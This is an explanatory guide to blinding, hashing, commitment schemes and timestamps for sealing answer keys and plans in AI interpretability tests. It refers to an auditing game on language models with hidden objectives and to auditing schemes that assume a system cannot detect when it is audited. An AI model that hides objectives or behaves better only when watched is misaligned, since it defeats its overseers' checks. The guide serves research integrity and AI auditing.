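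The red team both held the answer key and graded the reports, two roles that would ideally be more separate. This probably made no difference, because the grading criterion was specific and the results were not close. Team 4 found fewer than 15 per cent of the 52 behaviours, or at most seven.

The game provides less evidence about which auditing methods work best. Anthropic's shorter account, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also reports that an ordinary search by meaning found the documents equally well when given the winning auditor's query. However, the people who tried that search already knew the answer. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that in such follow-up tests they sometimes had to guess whether a blind auditor would have thought of the same query.

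### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have used blinding for decades. In some experiments that measure a constant, software adds the same secret offset to every result. The physicists can still see whether two analyses agree, because both contain the offset, but they can't see whether the answer is close to the value they expect. They remove the offset only after declaring the analysis final.

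LIGO, which searches for gravitational waves with detectors in the United States, used planted signals instead. A few people were allowed to insert a fake signal without telling their colleagues, who knew only that this could happen. In September 2010, LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy recorded what looked like two very dense objects spiralling into each other. The scientists analysed the signal for about six months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011 they met to open the "envelope" and learned that the signal had been planted.

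This showed that the scientists could detect a signal if one arrived, and gave them a reason to be careful with every candidate. A single planted signal couldn't show how often they would mistake noise for a real one, which is what null controls measure.

Both methods would be easy to copy for the 40 transcripts. A colleague could supply a dummy key with 20 positives and 20 negatives in random order, so that the researcher can debug the scoring script without learning anything about the real result. The colleague could also add an artificial signal to the activations in one of several spare batches, without saying which, to test whether the procedure finds it.

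### When the key depends on judgement

Nobody can build an answer key for questions that depend on a reader's judgement, such as whether an answer is sycophantic or a request is harmful. For these, the plan has to specify the rubric, the number of raters and how they will settle disagreements.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), also a preprint, Gao, Peng and colleagues had three language models rate 918 open-ended answers from 0 to 10 for hallucination, refusal or sycophancy. Two volunteers with no part in the experiments then independently rated 180 of the answers. They didn't know which model had written an answer, how strongly it had been steered, or how the language models had rated it. The 17 answers on which the volunteers differed by three points or more went to one of the paper's authors, who was also blind to the conditions.

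The volunteers' ratings were within one point of each other on 82 per cent of the answers. The language models' ratings were within one point of the final human score equally often, and correlated with it at 0.927. This agreement supports the study's finding that a published steering direction for refusal worked on multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusals in open-ended answers. Without the human ratings, a sceptic could have argued that the language models had missed the refusals. Some doubt remains, because the models' rank correlation with the human scores was lowest for refusal, at 0.65.

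Percentage agreement can be misleading for yes-or-no labels, since two raters who mostly answer no will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 34 of the 40 transcripts, or 85 per cent. If each calls 20 transcripts positive, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.35/0.5 = 0.70. If each calls only four positive, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. The raters would then agree on only one positive transcript.

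A label audit in *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows that kappa also depends on how uncertain answers are treated. The study, also a preprint, used 450 hand-labelled pairs of requests to test whether probes can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. After freezing the labels, the probes' scores and the cut-offs, Schwarz gave each of the 900 requests separately to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a fixed rubric and no other information.

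The model's verdicts matched 94.2 per cent of the labels and contradicted 18. Another 34 labels got no usable verdict because the model was uncertain or the request was blocked. Kappa was 0.958 with those 34 left out, but 0.889 with "uncertain" as a third category. Reporting only the higher figure would make the labels look more clear-cut than they are.

Schwarz did not change any labels. Before looking at the model's answers, Schwarz had defined two smaller sets of pairs, one without the contradicted labels (432 pairs) and one that also excluded the uncertain cases (402 pairs). Recalculating the results on these sets changed no AUROC by more than 0.024. Disputed labels therefore can't account for the study's main finding, which was that the probes' AUROC was 0.139 to 0.297 lower on the main set of matched pairs than on broad test data.

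An audit like this can't detect a mistake that both raters share, and here they worked from closely related rubrics. The audit also cast doubt on whether the two requests in each pair had the same framing, as intended, since the model judged that they did only 72 per cent of the time.

### Errors found after the key is open

Researchers will find some labelling mistakes only after scoring. They should report the score against the sealed key first, then the corrected score, with a list of every item whose label changed.

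Suppose again that the probe gets 248 of the 400 pairs right, for a sealed AUROC of 0.62, and the lowest-scoring transcript of all 40 is a positive. On rereading it, the researcher notices that the model did mention the hint, so the transcript should have been negative. There are now 19 positives and 21 negatives, which make 399 pairs. The remaining positives keep their 248 correct pairs and also outscore the relabelled transcript, which adds 19:

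corrected AUROC = (248 + 19) / 399 ≈ 0.67

One justified correction has moved the probe's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.67, past the registered threshold of 0.65. The paper should still report 0.62 as a failure of the registered test and give 0.67 as an exploratory result. Someone who doesn't know the scores should recheck the other 39 transcripts. The paper should then list every correction, including any that lower the AUROC, with the transcript's old and new labels, the passage that justifies the change, and whether the person who found the mistake knew the probe's score.

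Corrections of mechanical errors are easier to accept because others can check them. If a script swapped the two labels, for example, anyone can confirm it by reading a few transcripts. The order of reporting stays the same. If the corrections change the verdict and new transcripts are easy to produce, the best response is to fix the labelling procedure and rerun the test on new transcripts.

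## How does a cryptographic commitment to an answer key work?

Reporting the score against the sealed key first is a safeguard only if the key holder could not have swapped the key after seeing the predictions. A cryptographic commitment, here a published hash of the key, prevents a swap without revealing the key early.

### Hiding and binding

A commitment scheme is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the key from the published value. It is binding if the key holder can't later open that value to a different key. *ZK-Value* (2026), a system for valuing private data sets, relies on both properties. In the 40-transcript test, hiding stops the predictor from learning the labels before predicting them, and binding stops the key holder from changing the labels after publishing the commitment. A researcher who works alone already knows the key, so only binding matters.

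Whether a hash provides these guarantees depends on three properties of the hash function:

- **Preimage resistance:** given only a hash, nobody can find a file that produces it.
- **Second-preimage resistance:** given a file, nobody can find a different file with the same hash.
- **Collision resistance:** nobody can find any two different files with the same hash, even if they are free to choose both.

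"Nobody can" means no known method is practical. For SHA-256, trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts to break either of the first two properties and about 2^128 to find a collision.

Hiding needs preimage resistance and contents that are hard to guess. Strictly, these are not quite enough, because a function could be impossible to reverse and still reveal half of its input, but nobody has found such a leak in SHA-256. Binding needs collision resistance, because a dishonest author could prepare two versions of the file with the same hash. Second-preimage resistance is enough to stop an outsider from replacing an honest author's file.

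### Sealing and opening the key

Suppose the key is a file called `key.csv`, with a heading and then 40 lines that each give a transcript's number and its label, 1 or 0. Before the test, the key holder runs three commands on a Linux computer:

```
openssl rand -hex 16 > sealed.txt
cat key.csv >> sealed.txt
sha256sum sealed.txt > commitment.txt
```

The first command writes a nonce of 128 random bits as 32 characters. The second adds the key underneath, and the third hashes the result. The commitment is therefore:

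c = SHA-256(nonce, key file)

The key holder publishes `commitment.txt` and keeps `sealed.txt` private. The nonce always has the same length, so there is only one way to split the file into nonce and key. If the length could vary, the key holder could later claim that the first few labels belonged to the nonce.

Once the predictor has frozen the 40 scores, the key holder reveals `sealed.txt` without changing a byte. Anyone can then put the two files in one folder and check them:

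```
sha256sum -c commitment.txt
```

The command prints `sealed.txt: OK` if the hashes match and `FAILED` if they don't. On a Mac, `shasum -a 256` does the same job as `sha256sum`.

To detect a changed key, readers need the copy of `commitment.txt` that the key holder posted before the test. If they use a copy that came in the same download as the key, the key holder could have changed the key and hashed it again, and the check would still print OK. Proving when a hash was posted requires separate evidence.

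### Why the nonce matters

Without the nonce, the hash would give the key away. Suppose the predictor knows the layout of the file and knows that 20 of the 40 transcripts are positive. The number of possible keys is then:

C(40, 20) = 40! / (20! × 20!) = 137,846,528,820 ≈ 1.4 × 10^11

The predictor can write a program that generates each of these keys, hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. At a billion guesses a second, which a good graphics card can easily manage, trying them all takes 138 seconds. If the predictor doesn't know how many transcripts are positive, there are 2^40 keys to try, which takes about 18 minutes. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this, because the predictor never has to work backwards from the hash.

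Recovering the key is even easier for someone with a rough idea of the answers. If the predictor labels the transcripts independently and agrees with the key on at least 34 of the 40, the key is one of about 4.6 million that differ from the predictor's labels in at most six places. Checking them all takes under five milliseconds. A longer key is therefore not a reliable defence, because a predictor who can label nearly all of it correctly has few alternatives to try.

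With the nonce added, anyone trying to guess the key must also guess the nonce. There are 2^128 possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so ruling out a single candidate key would take about 10^22 years at the same speed. This works only if the nonce is random and stays secret until the reveal. If the nonce were a project name or a date, someone could test each candidate key by trying only the plausible names or dates.

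### Hashmarks

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test language models on subjects such as bioterrorism, where publishing the correct answers could be dangerous. Experts write questions and hash each answer together with its question. An auditor then publishes the questions and hashes. A developer can hash a model's answers in the same way and count the matches without seeing the correct answers.

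The auditor doesn't see the answers either, which makes it hard to weed out bad questions. Bricman's solution is to send each question to the other experts, who hash their own answers. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree.

Here the question serves as a salt, a value that goes into the hash but is public from the start. A salt stops attackers from looking up answers in a table of hashes computed in advance, since every question needs its own table. Attackers can still guess, because they can check a guess the same way honest users check their answers. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers with one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, and warns that a yes-or-no answer would be trivial to recover. He also proposes a deliberately slow hash function, argon2id, with settings that he estimates would limit one core of an ordinary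 processor to about one guess a minute. He concedes that attackers could still save time by having a language model suggest the most likely answers first.

A hashmark would protect the labels of the 40 transcripts poorly. If the key holder hashed each label separately, anyone could recover the key with 40 guesses, since a label that isn't 1 must be 0. At Bricman's speed of one guess per minute, that takes 40 minutes. Hashing the whole key at once would raise the time to about 260,000 years on one core, but a predictor who agreed with the key on 34 transcripts could recover it in about three days with a thousand cores. Adding a secret nonce gives much stronger protection and takes no extra effort, although nobody can then check a guess until the key holder reveals the file.

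### What a shortened hash can prove

A SHA-256 hash has 64 hex digits, and some authors print only the first few to save space. This makes binding much weaker. Each digit carries four bits, so eight digits can take only 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion.

Before the test, a dishonest author could prepare two sealed files, one with each version of the key, and change the nonce in each until the two files' hashes share their first eight digits. The changes wouldn't stand out because a nonce looks random anyway. With 2^16 (65,536) variants of each file, there are 2^32 pairs, and on average one of them will match. The author publishes the shared eight digits and later reveals whichever version suits the result.

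An author who has already published the digits for one file, and only then wants a different file to match, has a harder task. That file has to match one particular value, so each attempt gives only one chance. The table shows both cases, again at a billion hashes a second:

| Digits printed | Variants of each version, if prepared in advance | Time | Attempts to match one published value | Time |
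|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2^16 | Under a millisecond | 2^32 | 4 seconds |
| 12 | 2^24 | Under a tenth of a second | 2^48 | 3 days |
| 16 | 2^32 | Under 10 seconds | 2^64 | 585 years |
| 64 | 2^128 | Over 10^22 years | 2^256 | Over 10^60 years |

Sixteen digits are therefore reasonable protection against second thoughts, but not against an author who planned to cheat from the start.

Eight digits of a hash offer almost no protection. In about two minutes, an author could prepare 30 plans that each name a different layer and whose hashes share the same eight digits. The author could then test every layer and reveal the plan for the best one. A useless probe would pass the 0.65 threshold as often as it would with no plan.

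Several 2026 preprints print shortened hashes, and there is no sign that anyone used them to cheat. A shortened hash does no harm if readers can get the full one or the file itself from the time of the freeze:

- *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists 12 digits for its analysis plans, but the original plans accompany the paper along with their hashes.
- Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, prints eight digits for two files of results, which readers can rebuild from the public data and code.
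- Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, shortens the hashes in a table of runs to eight digits for readability. The full identifiers are in a private archive, so outsiders can't check them yet.

Full hashes fit easily in an appendix. *ContextEcho* prints all 15 of its hashes, and *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) prints full hashes even for the notes that record its deviations.

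### Files that fail the check for innocent reasons

Even bytes that don't show on the screen change a hash. The word "hello" has this SHA-256 hash:

`2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

With a line break after it, the hash is:

`5891b5b522d5df086d0ff0b110fbd9d21bb4fc7163af34d08286a2e846f6be03`

Line breaks cause trouble because Windows normally marks the end of a line with two characters and Linux with one, and git can convert between them unnoticed. In one of Bronder's runs, the program meant to replay the experiment from its source files failed for this reason, so Bronder recovered the scores from the stored responses instead. A key holder can prevent the conversion by adding the line `sealed.txt -text` to git's `.gitattributes` file. Stating the format also helps. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reproduces its sealed plan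 byte for byte in an appendix and notes that the plan uses Linux line endings.

Field order causes a similar problem. The records `{"id": 17, "label": 1}` and `{"label": 1, "id": 17}` mean the same thing but have different hashes. Opening and saving a key in a spreadsheet program can also change it, for example by turning transcript 007 into transcript 7. The easiest solution is to store the exact file that was hashed and never regenerate it. Researchers who have to rebuild a file from data need a canonical form, a fixed rule for the order, spacing and encoding of the fields. *MemMark* (2026), which seals an AI agent's decisions about what to store in its memory, puts the inputs into such a form before hashing them.

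Later additions can break a match too. *LuthorSQL* (2026) hashed each registration when it was written, then added run records and amendments underneath. The hashes still match the opening sections of all but one file. That file had a placeholder for run details that was later filled in, so its hash matches only the first saved version. Putting the run details in a separate file would have avoided this.

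Anonymous review caused hash mismatches for *ContextEcho*. *Credit Without Ground Truth* avoids this problem by providing one set of hashes for the original files and another for the anonymised copies.

### A plan with its hash in its own header

A file can't easily contain its own hash, because writing the hash into the file changes the file and therefore its hash. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) nevertheless stored each plan's hash in the plan's header so that a program could check it.

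The study, a preprint, tested whether three language models could work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds, such as one where force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Many of the criteria for passing are ordinary sentences, which a researcher could easily reword after a disappointing result. Zhang therefore set up a program that recomputes the hash whenever someone saves or proposes a change to the repository. The program rejects any change that alters even one character of the plan without updating the header.

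The program must leave the stored hash out of its calculation. Readers who check by hand must leave out the same characters, but the instructions in Zhang's appendix are only to recompute the hash of the file. Anyone who hashes the whole file, including the header, should expect a mismatch even if the plan is intact. Keeping the hash in a separate file, such as `commitment.txt`, is simpler.

The automatic check is good at catching accidental edits, but it can't stop an author who changes the plan and updates the header at the same time. Zhang points out that such an edit would be visible in the repository's history. The five full hashes printed in the paper provide a second record.

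Two of the three worlds have two sealed plans each. After the first round, Zhang added a paragraph to a prompt asking the models for a smaller and better organised set of rules. This raised the pass rate in both worlds, and the headline results come from the second round. The paper discloses this, so a reader can see which plan each result belongs to. The second-round results are still less independent than a reader might assume from the hashes alone, because Zhang had seen the first round when writing the second plan.

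### Lost nonces and broken hash functions

If the key holder loses the nonce, nobody can open the commitment. The key alone isn't enough, and guessing the nonce would take the key holder as long as it would take an attacker. To everyone else, an honest loss looks the same as a refusal to reveal an embarrassing key. Storing the nonce and the key in one file, as the commands above do, lets a single backup protect both.

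The hash function also has to be secure. MD5, an older function that produces 32 hex digits, is still common for checking downloads, but it is not collision-resistant. Cryptographers published collisions in 2004, and an ordinary laptop can now find one in seconds, so an author could prepare two versions of the answer key with the same full MD5 hash. MD5 does still have second-preimage resistance so far, meaning that it is impractical to create a file that matches the hash of one somebody else has already published.

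Rocchia used MD5 hashes to commit to a list of 100 pairs of test cases and the code for an experiment on whether models report that data is missing. Using MD5 does little harm here because Rocchia published the protocol, code and cases before the first measured run, so readers can compare those files directly. When a key stays secret until the end, readers have only the hash, so MD5 would not be good enough, and SHA-256 is just as easy to use.

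### Sealing the predictions

The predictor's 40 frozen scores usually don't need to be secret. If the key holder has already sealed the key, the predictor can publish them.

Committing to the scores is useful when they could still influence a decision, such as how a rater settles disputed labels. This commitment also needs a nonce, because 40 yes-or-no predictions are as easy to guess as 40 labels. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a system in which one language model grades another's answers without knowing which model wrote them. The system reveals the other model's identity only after committing to the grade. If the grades ran from 1 to 10, anyone could work out the grade from a bare hash in at most ten guesses.

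In a competition, an entrant could also copy a rival's hash without seeing the file, wait for the rival to reveal the file, and then reveal the same one. Including each entrant's name in the file before hashing it prevents this.

Binding applies to each commitment separately, so it can't stop someone from making too many. A predictor could seal the scores from 30 layers in 30 files and reveal only the file with the best score, and all the hashes would still match their files. The predictor therefore has to state the number of commitments in the plan and open them all.

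*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) shows one way to keep count of commitments. It seals lists of topics that are expected to become important. The project withdrew earlier versions of some lists before circulating them, but it left the old seals in place and declared each withdrawal in a later sealed record. For two of its bets, it also sealed the full set of candidate topics, so that it can later calculate how well random picks from that set would have done.

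### Committing to a random seed

If a script can rebuild the key from a random seed, the key holder can commit to the script and the seed instead of the labels. The seed has to be long so that nobody can guess it. Researchers often use 42 or the date, and even trying every 32-bit seed would take only about four seconds. A random 128-bit seed is too hard to guess, so it needs no separate nonce.

A seed can be public when the data don't need to stay secret. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives its master seed, 20260805, so that anyone can regenerate the data and compare them with the published hashes.

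Bronder's experiment, which needed secret seeds, tested whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to accept a false claim presented as a tool call result than one presented as plain text. For two of the three studies, Bronder committed to the seeds before the runs, revealed them afterward, and replayed the script to confirm that it produced the same trials.

On the first attempt at the third study, a faulty PowerShell command produced a seed of 32 zero bytes. The hash of such a seed looks as random as any other, so the hash alone could not reveal the fault, but anyone who tried zeros would have found the seed. The run stopped after three failed connections with no response from the model, and Bronder closed it and registered a replacement with a fresh seed. Looking at the nonce or seed before hashing it is a quick way to catch this kind of fault.

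A commitment shows that the seed stayed the same, but not that the author picked it at random. An author could try thousands of seeds and commit to one that puts the easiest transcripts in a convenient group. *How far does a hash-only sender go?* (2026), a study of sending short messages in as few bits as possible, chose 1,000 of 2,376 messages by computing a hash for each from a seeded string and taking those with the smallest hashes. Anyone can repeat that selection, but the method doesn't stop a researcher from trying several seeds first. The paper says that nobody read the list of selected messages before it was fixed.

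To rule out such a search, the author can first publish a commitment to a seed and then ask someone else for a random number. The script uses a hash of the two. Neither person can control the result, because the author committed to the seed before seeing the other number, and the other person supplied that number while the seed was still secret. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), the second number comes from a beacon, a public service that regularly issues random values. An organisation commits to a collection of private files, and the beacon's output then determines which files it must reveal.

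The same idea works for choosing which cases to check. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems in use, the auditor draws a random list of future cases and publishes a commitment to the list before the first case arrives. The commitment is hiding, so the system can't behave better on the audited cases than on the rest, and binding, so the auditor can't swap cases after seeing the results. The proposal assumes that the system can't detect the auditing in some other way. A researcher with 400 transcripts who can label only 40 could choose those 40 the same way.

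### Revealing one item at a time

With a single hash of the whole key, the key holder has to reveal all the labels or none. This is inconvenient if, say, two people disagree about transcript 17 and the key holder wants to save the other 39 labels for a later test. To reveal one label alone, the key holder must have committed to each label separately.

The straightforward way is to give every label its own nonce and publish a list of 40 hashes. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* does this for the ranked topics in two of its bets, with a 16-byte salt for each position and one more hash over the whole list. The nonces must differ because opening a commitment reveals its nonce. If all the labels shared one nonce, anyone could use it after the first opening to work out the other labels by trying both possible values for each.

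A Merkle tree needs only one published hash, however many items there are. *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for evaluating private data, gives a standard definition. With a nonce added for each label, the steps are:

1. Compute a leaf for each transcript: leaf = SHA-256("leaf", position, nonce, label).
2. Hash the leaves in pairs: node = SHA-256("node", left, right).
3. Hash the results in pairs again, and repeat until one hash, the root, is left.
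4. Publish the root.

Suppose there are four transcripts, with leaves L1 to L4. The tree has two nodes, N12 = SHA-256("node", L1, L2) and N34 = SHA-256("node", L3, L4), and the root is SHA-256("node", N12, N34). To open transcript 3, the key holder reveals its label and nonce along with L4 and N12. A reader computes L3 from the label and nonce, N34 from L3 and L4, and the root from N12 and N34. If the computed root matches the published one, the label is the one the key holder committed to. The reader learns nothing about the other three labels.

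Each leaf includes its position, which stops the key holder from moving a label to another transcript. The words "leaf" and "node" stop anyone from presenting a hash from higher up in the tree as a leaf.

The number of extra hashes a reader needs is log₂ of the number of items, rounded up, which is six for 40 transcripts and 20 for a million. A plain list of hashes is just as practical for 40 transcripts, but trees are more useful for very long lists. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a tree to reveal single values as part of a method for verifying a model's output.

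Opening only some of the labels can still reveal more than intended. If everyone knows that the key has 20 positives, opening all 20 shows that the remaining labels are negative. The key holder could also open only the labels that the probe got right, so the plan should name the items to be opened or use a randomness beacon to select them.

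## What shows that the seal came before the result?

A seal protects a test only if it came before the result, and a hash can't show that. Suppose a researcher scores all 30 layers on Monday and gets the best AUROC, 0.69, at layer 19. On Tuesday the researcher writes a plan that names layer 19, dates it Sunday and hashes it. The plan will match its hash whenever anyone checks, because it hasn't changed since Tuesday.

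Readers therefore need separate evidence of the date. Its strength depends mostly on whom they have to trust, and this table runs from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence of the date | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| A date in the paper or the plan | The author |
| The date of a git commit | The author, whose computer sets it |
| A push to a public server | The company that runs the server, if it shows when the push arrived |
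| A registration on OSF | The organisation that runs OSF |
| An RFC 3161 timestamp | One timestamp authority, its clock and its signing key |
| An entry in a transparency log | The log's operator, or at least one independent watcher |
| A Bitcoin-anchored timestamp | The Bitcoin network as a whole, but no single organisation |

Git dates look more official than they are. Git normally copies the date from the computer's clock, but an author can type in any other:

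```
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="2026-01-05T09:00" GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="2026-01-05T09:00" git commit -m "Freeze plan"
```

Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, so an author can't insert a backdated commit unnoticed into a history that other people have already copied. But the author can rebuild the whole history before publishing it. Pushing it to GitHub helps only if readers can tell when it arrived, because the dates GitHub shows beside commits come from the author's machine. A copy in an outside archive, such as the Internet Archive, is better evidence because the archive adds its own date.

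### How an outside service fixes a date

The Open Science Framework (OSF) is a website run by the non-profit Center for Open Science. When a researcher registers a plan, OSF makes a read-only copy and records the date. The researcher can keep the registration private for up to four years or withdraw it, but a withdrawal leaves a public notice. Because OSF stores the plan and not just its hash, the researcher can't lose it.

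RFC 3161 is a technical specification from 2001 for timestamps that anyone can check. The researcher's computer sends a file's hash to a timestamp authority, often a company that also issues security certificates for websites. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. It never sees the file. On the computer that holds `sealed.txt`, one command prepares the request and another checks the reply:

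```
openssl ts -query -data sealed.txt -sha256 -cert -out request.tsq
openssl ts -verify -data sealed.txt -in reply.tsr -CAfile authority.pem
```

A dishonest authority could sign a false date, and so could anyone who stole its key. Timestamps from two unrelated authorities make a successful forgery much less likely, because both would have to be false.

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can only add to. Web browsers use such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates, and software developers use them for signed releases. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root. Independent watchers save the roots and check that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the operator inserted an entry on Wednesday and dated it Monday, the new tree would not be consistent with the root saved on Monday, and the operator could hide this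 only with the help of everyone who had saved that root.

Bitcoin, the digital currency, keeps its payments in a chain of blocks, each containing the hash of the one before. Computers around the world compete to add the next block, about every ten minutes, by doing an enormous amount of trial-and-error hashing. Anyone who wanted to backdate an entry would have to redo that work for its block and every later one. OpenTimestamps, a free tool, makes this practical:

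1. The researcher runs `ots stamp commitment.txt`, which sends a hash to several servers.
2. Each server combines it with other people's hashes in a Merkle tree and puts the root into a single Bitcoin transaction.
3. The researcher gets back a small proof file with the hashes that link `commitment.txt` to that transaction.
4. A reader recomputes the path and looks up the date of the block.

The order in the middle of the table is debatable, since OSF and a timestamp authority are both single organisations. The methods also differ in precision. Bitcoin's rules let a block's date be wrong by up to about two hours, whereas a timestamp authority is normally accurate to the second. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, one plan entered the repository only 77 minutes before the first data it covered, so a Bitcoin timestamp could not have settled which came first. The simplest solution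 is to seal the plan in the evening and start the test the next day.

### The data need a date as well

All of these methods show that a plan existed by a certain time, but not that the data came later. A researcher who tested the 40 transcripts in March can still get a genuine April timestamp for the plan.

Researchers can show that data are new by building something unpredictable into them. Suppose the plan gets its timestamp on Monday, and a script picks the test questions using a number that a public randomness beacon issues at noon on Tuesday. Nobody could have known before then which questions the script would pick.

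However, the beacon dates only the selection of transcripts. If the script picks 40 transcripts from a pool of 400, the researcher could already have scored the whole pool in private and chosen the layer that did best. If the probes at 30 independent layers were all useless, this would raise the chance that the chosen probe passes the 0.65 threshold from 5 per cent to about 15 per cent. It is therefore better to use the beacon's number to generate new questions than to choose among existing ones.

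### Seeding the experiment with the plan

Mazor, Mazor and Mukamel (2017), in *Pre-registration: a cryptographic approach*, get similar evidence without any outside service. Their method, preRNG, uses the hash of the plan to decide the random parts of the experiment, so the plan has to exist before the data do:

1. The researcher puts the hypothesis, the code that runs the experiment and the analysis code into one folder.
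2. The researcher compresses the folder and computes its SHA-256 hash.
3. A random-number generator takes the hash as its seed and sets the order of events.
4. The researcher runs the experiment in that order, then publishes the folder and the data.
5. A reader hashes the folder, regenerates the order and checks whether the data fit it.

The supplement demonstrates this on a brain-imaging study with one participant, written up as a paper by "Alice" and a check by "Bob". The participant opened and closed her left or right fist when cued by an arrow. Each of the four runs had ten left-hand and ten right-hand blocks, in an order set by the hash.

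Alice's hypothesis was about the cerebellum, but Bob checked the motor cortex because it reliably responds to hand movements, so the check didn't depend on whether her hypothesis was true. The activity fitted the order from Alice's folder. When Bob added a row of # symbols to her analysis file, the hash gave a different order, and the apparent activation was orders of magnitude weaker. He also tried every swap of one left-hand block with one right-hand block in the same run, and none of the 400 altered orders fitted the activity better than the original.

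To change her plan after seeing the data, Alice would have needed a new folder whose hash gave the old order. Each run has C(20, 10) = 184,756 possible orders, so the four runs together have about 1.2 × 10^21. Trying that many folders at a billion a second would take about 37,000 years, but with a single run it would take less than a millisecond. The search is also easy if the random-number generator accepts only a 32-bit seed, because a computer then needs only seconds to search every order the generator can produce, however long the experiment is.

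Mazor and colleagues suggest adding a short randomised block to experiments that otherwise have too little randomness. They also address noisy data, where another order may fit slightly better than the true one by chance. The reader can then check whether the best-fitting order is close to the planned one. With 200 events, half of each kind, the probability that an unrelated order would agree on more than 180 of them is below 2^-110.

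They concede that preRNG can't stop a researcher from repeating an experiment and reporting only the run that worked. In a study with several participants, they suggest using each participant's data to help set the order of events for the next one. If the researcher dropped a participant, the next one's order of events could then no longer be reproduced from the reported data. A researcher could still test several people as participant 5 and continue with whoever gave the best result, so they also suggest committing to the next participant's identity in advance, where a public identifier exists.

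Repetition is a bigger problem in interpretability. The method would be easy to apply to the 40 transcripts. The plan's hash could decide which of four answers each hint points to, which gives 4^40 possible patterns. Because there is no measurement noise, readers could compare the prompts with the plan exactly.

But generating new transcripts takes minutes, while collecting new scans takes another scanning session. If a useless probe scores 0.55, the researcher can add a comma to the plan, get a new hash, and use it to generate new hints and transcripts. About one plan in 20 will pass by chance, and its transcripts will match its hash. Combining the hash with a beacon's random number doesn't solve this, because the researcher could timestamp 20 plans that differ only by a comma and use the same number with all of them.

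### Private runs and spare seals

A timestamp can't show that a researcher sealed only one file. Suppose a researcher has to predict whether a probe will reach an AUROC of 0.65, whether it will beat a word-count classifier, and whether it will also work on a second model. These three yes-or-no predictions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. The researcher seals eight files, one for each outcome, and timestamps them all. After the test, the researcher reveals only the file that got all three predictions right, which has a matching hash and a genuine timestamp.

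Readers won't ask about the other seven hashes if they don't know about them. Covering every combination of outcomes for ten yes-or-no predictions would take 1,024 files, which a script can write and hash in under a second. The researcher can timestamp one Merkle root for all the files and later reveal only the leaf that matches the result. The path from that leaf to the root wouldn't look suspicious, because timestamping services routinely combine hashes from unrelated users in this way.

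A private run is even easier to hide. After the search on Monday, the researcher could get a genuine timestamp on Tuesday for a plan that names layer 19, then run the official test on Wednesday. The saved probe would give the same scores on the same transcripts, so the AUROC would again be 0.69. Every check would succeed, but the plan would not have made a useless probe any less likely to pass the test.

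Readers usually learn that someone looked at results early only if the author tells them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that two follow-up experiments shared a registration and that one finished first. Its results were read three times while the other was still collecting data, the first time by the author's AI coding assistant. The paper says the second experiment's protocol didn't change, it ran to its planned size, and nobody looked at its results early. No timestamp could reveal the early readings or confirm that account.

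### Making spare seals and private runs less useful

A public ledger would list every seal under its author's name, with a running number and eventually the opened file. If journals accepted only seals on the ledger, an author would gain nothing by keeping others off it. Someone who wanted to seal a prediction for each of eight outcomes would then have to post eight seals where everyone could count them. The ledger would still need a way to stop people from registering under several names.

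A common file format would make the entries easier to compare. One developer has proposed PRML as a standard way to pre-register machine learning evaluations, but the field has not adopted it. A standard format can't by itself show that the seal came before the result, because an author can fill in and hash a form after the test as easily as before it.

A ledger doesn't reveal private runs. Ruling them out requires a test on something that did not exist when the author sealed the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to language models by running the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after the plan. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) call this a stronger standard than their own, because freezing the rules doesn't prevent researchers from tuning a method to a model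 they already have.

This approach has a drawback for probes. A probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's, so the plan would have to specify how to train the probe and choose a layer. The researcher would then be testing a broader claim than the original, and a result that failed on the new model might still be true of the old one.

Another option is to let somebody else run the test. The researcher sends the saved probe, with its layer already fixed, to a colleague, who generates 40 new transcripts, labels them and reports the AUROC. The order of events then matters much less because the researcher never has the test data. The colleague must still count submissions, because a researcher who kept sending useless probes would eventually get one that passed. This is easy when the model's weights are public. It is also the only one of these remedies that protects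 against both spare seals and private runs using today's models, so it is probably the best choice if a colleague is willing.

### Four records from 2026

Four preprints from 2026, none of them peer reviewed, show how researchers date their seals in practice:

| Study | Evidence of the date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *ContextEcho* | Dates written in the plans | Readers have only the authors' word |
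| *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* | Git history, with a copy on GitHub | The author's computer set the dates |
| Xu and Chen, fourth study | OSF registration, then a git commit | Some promised hashes were not published in time |
| Kwon | The author's own record of sealing times | One rule was resealed during scoring |

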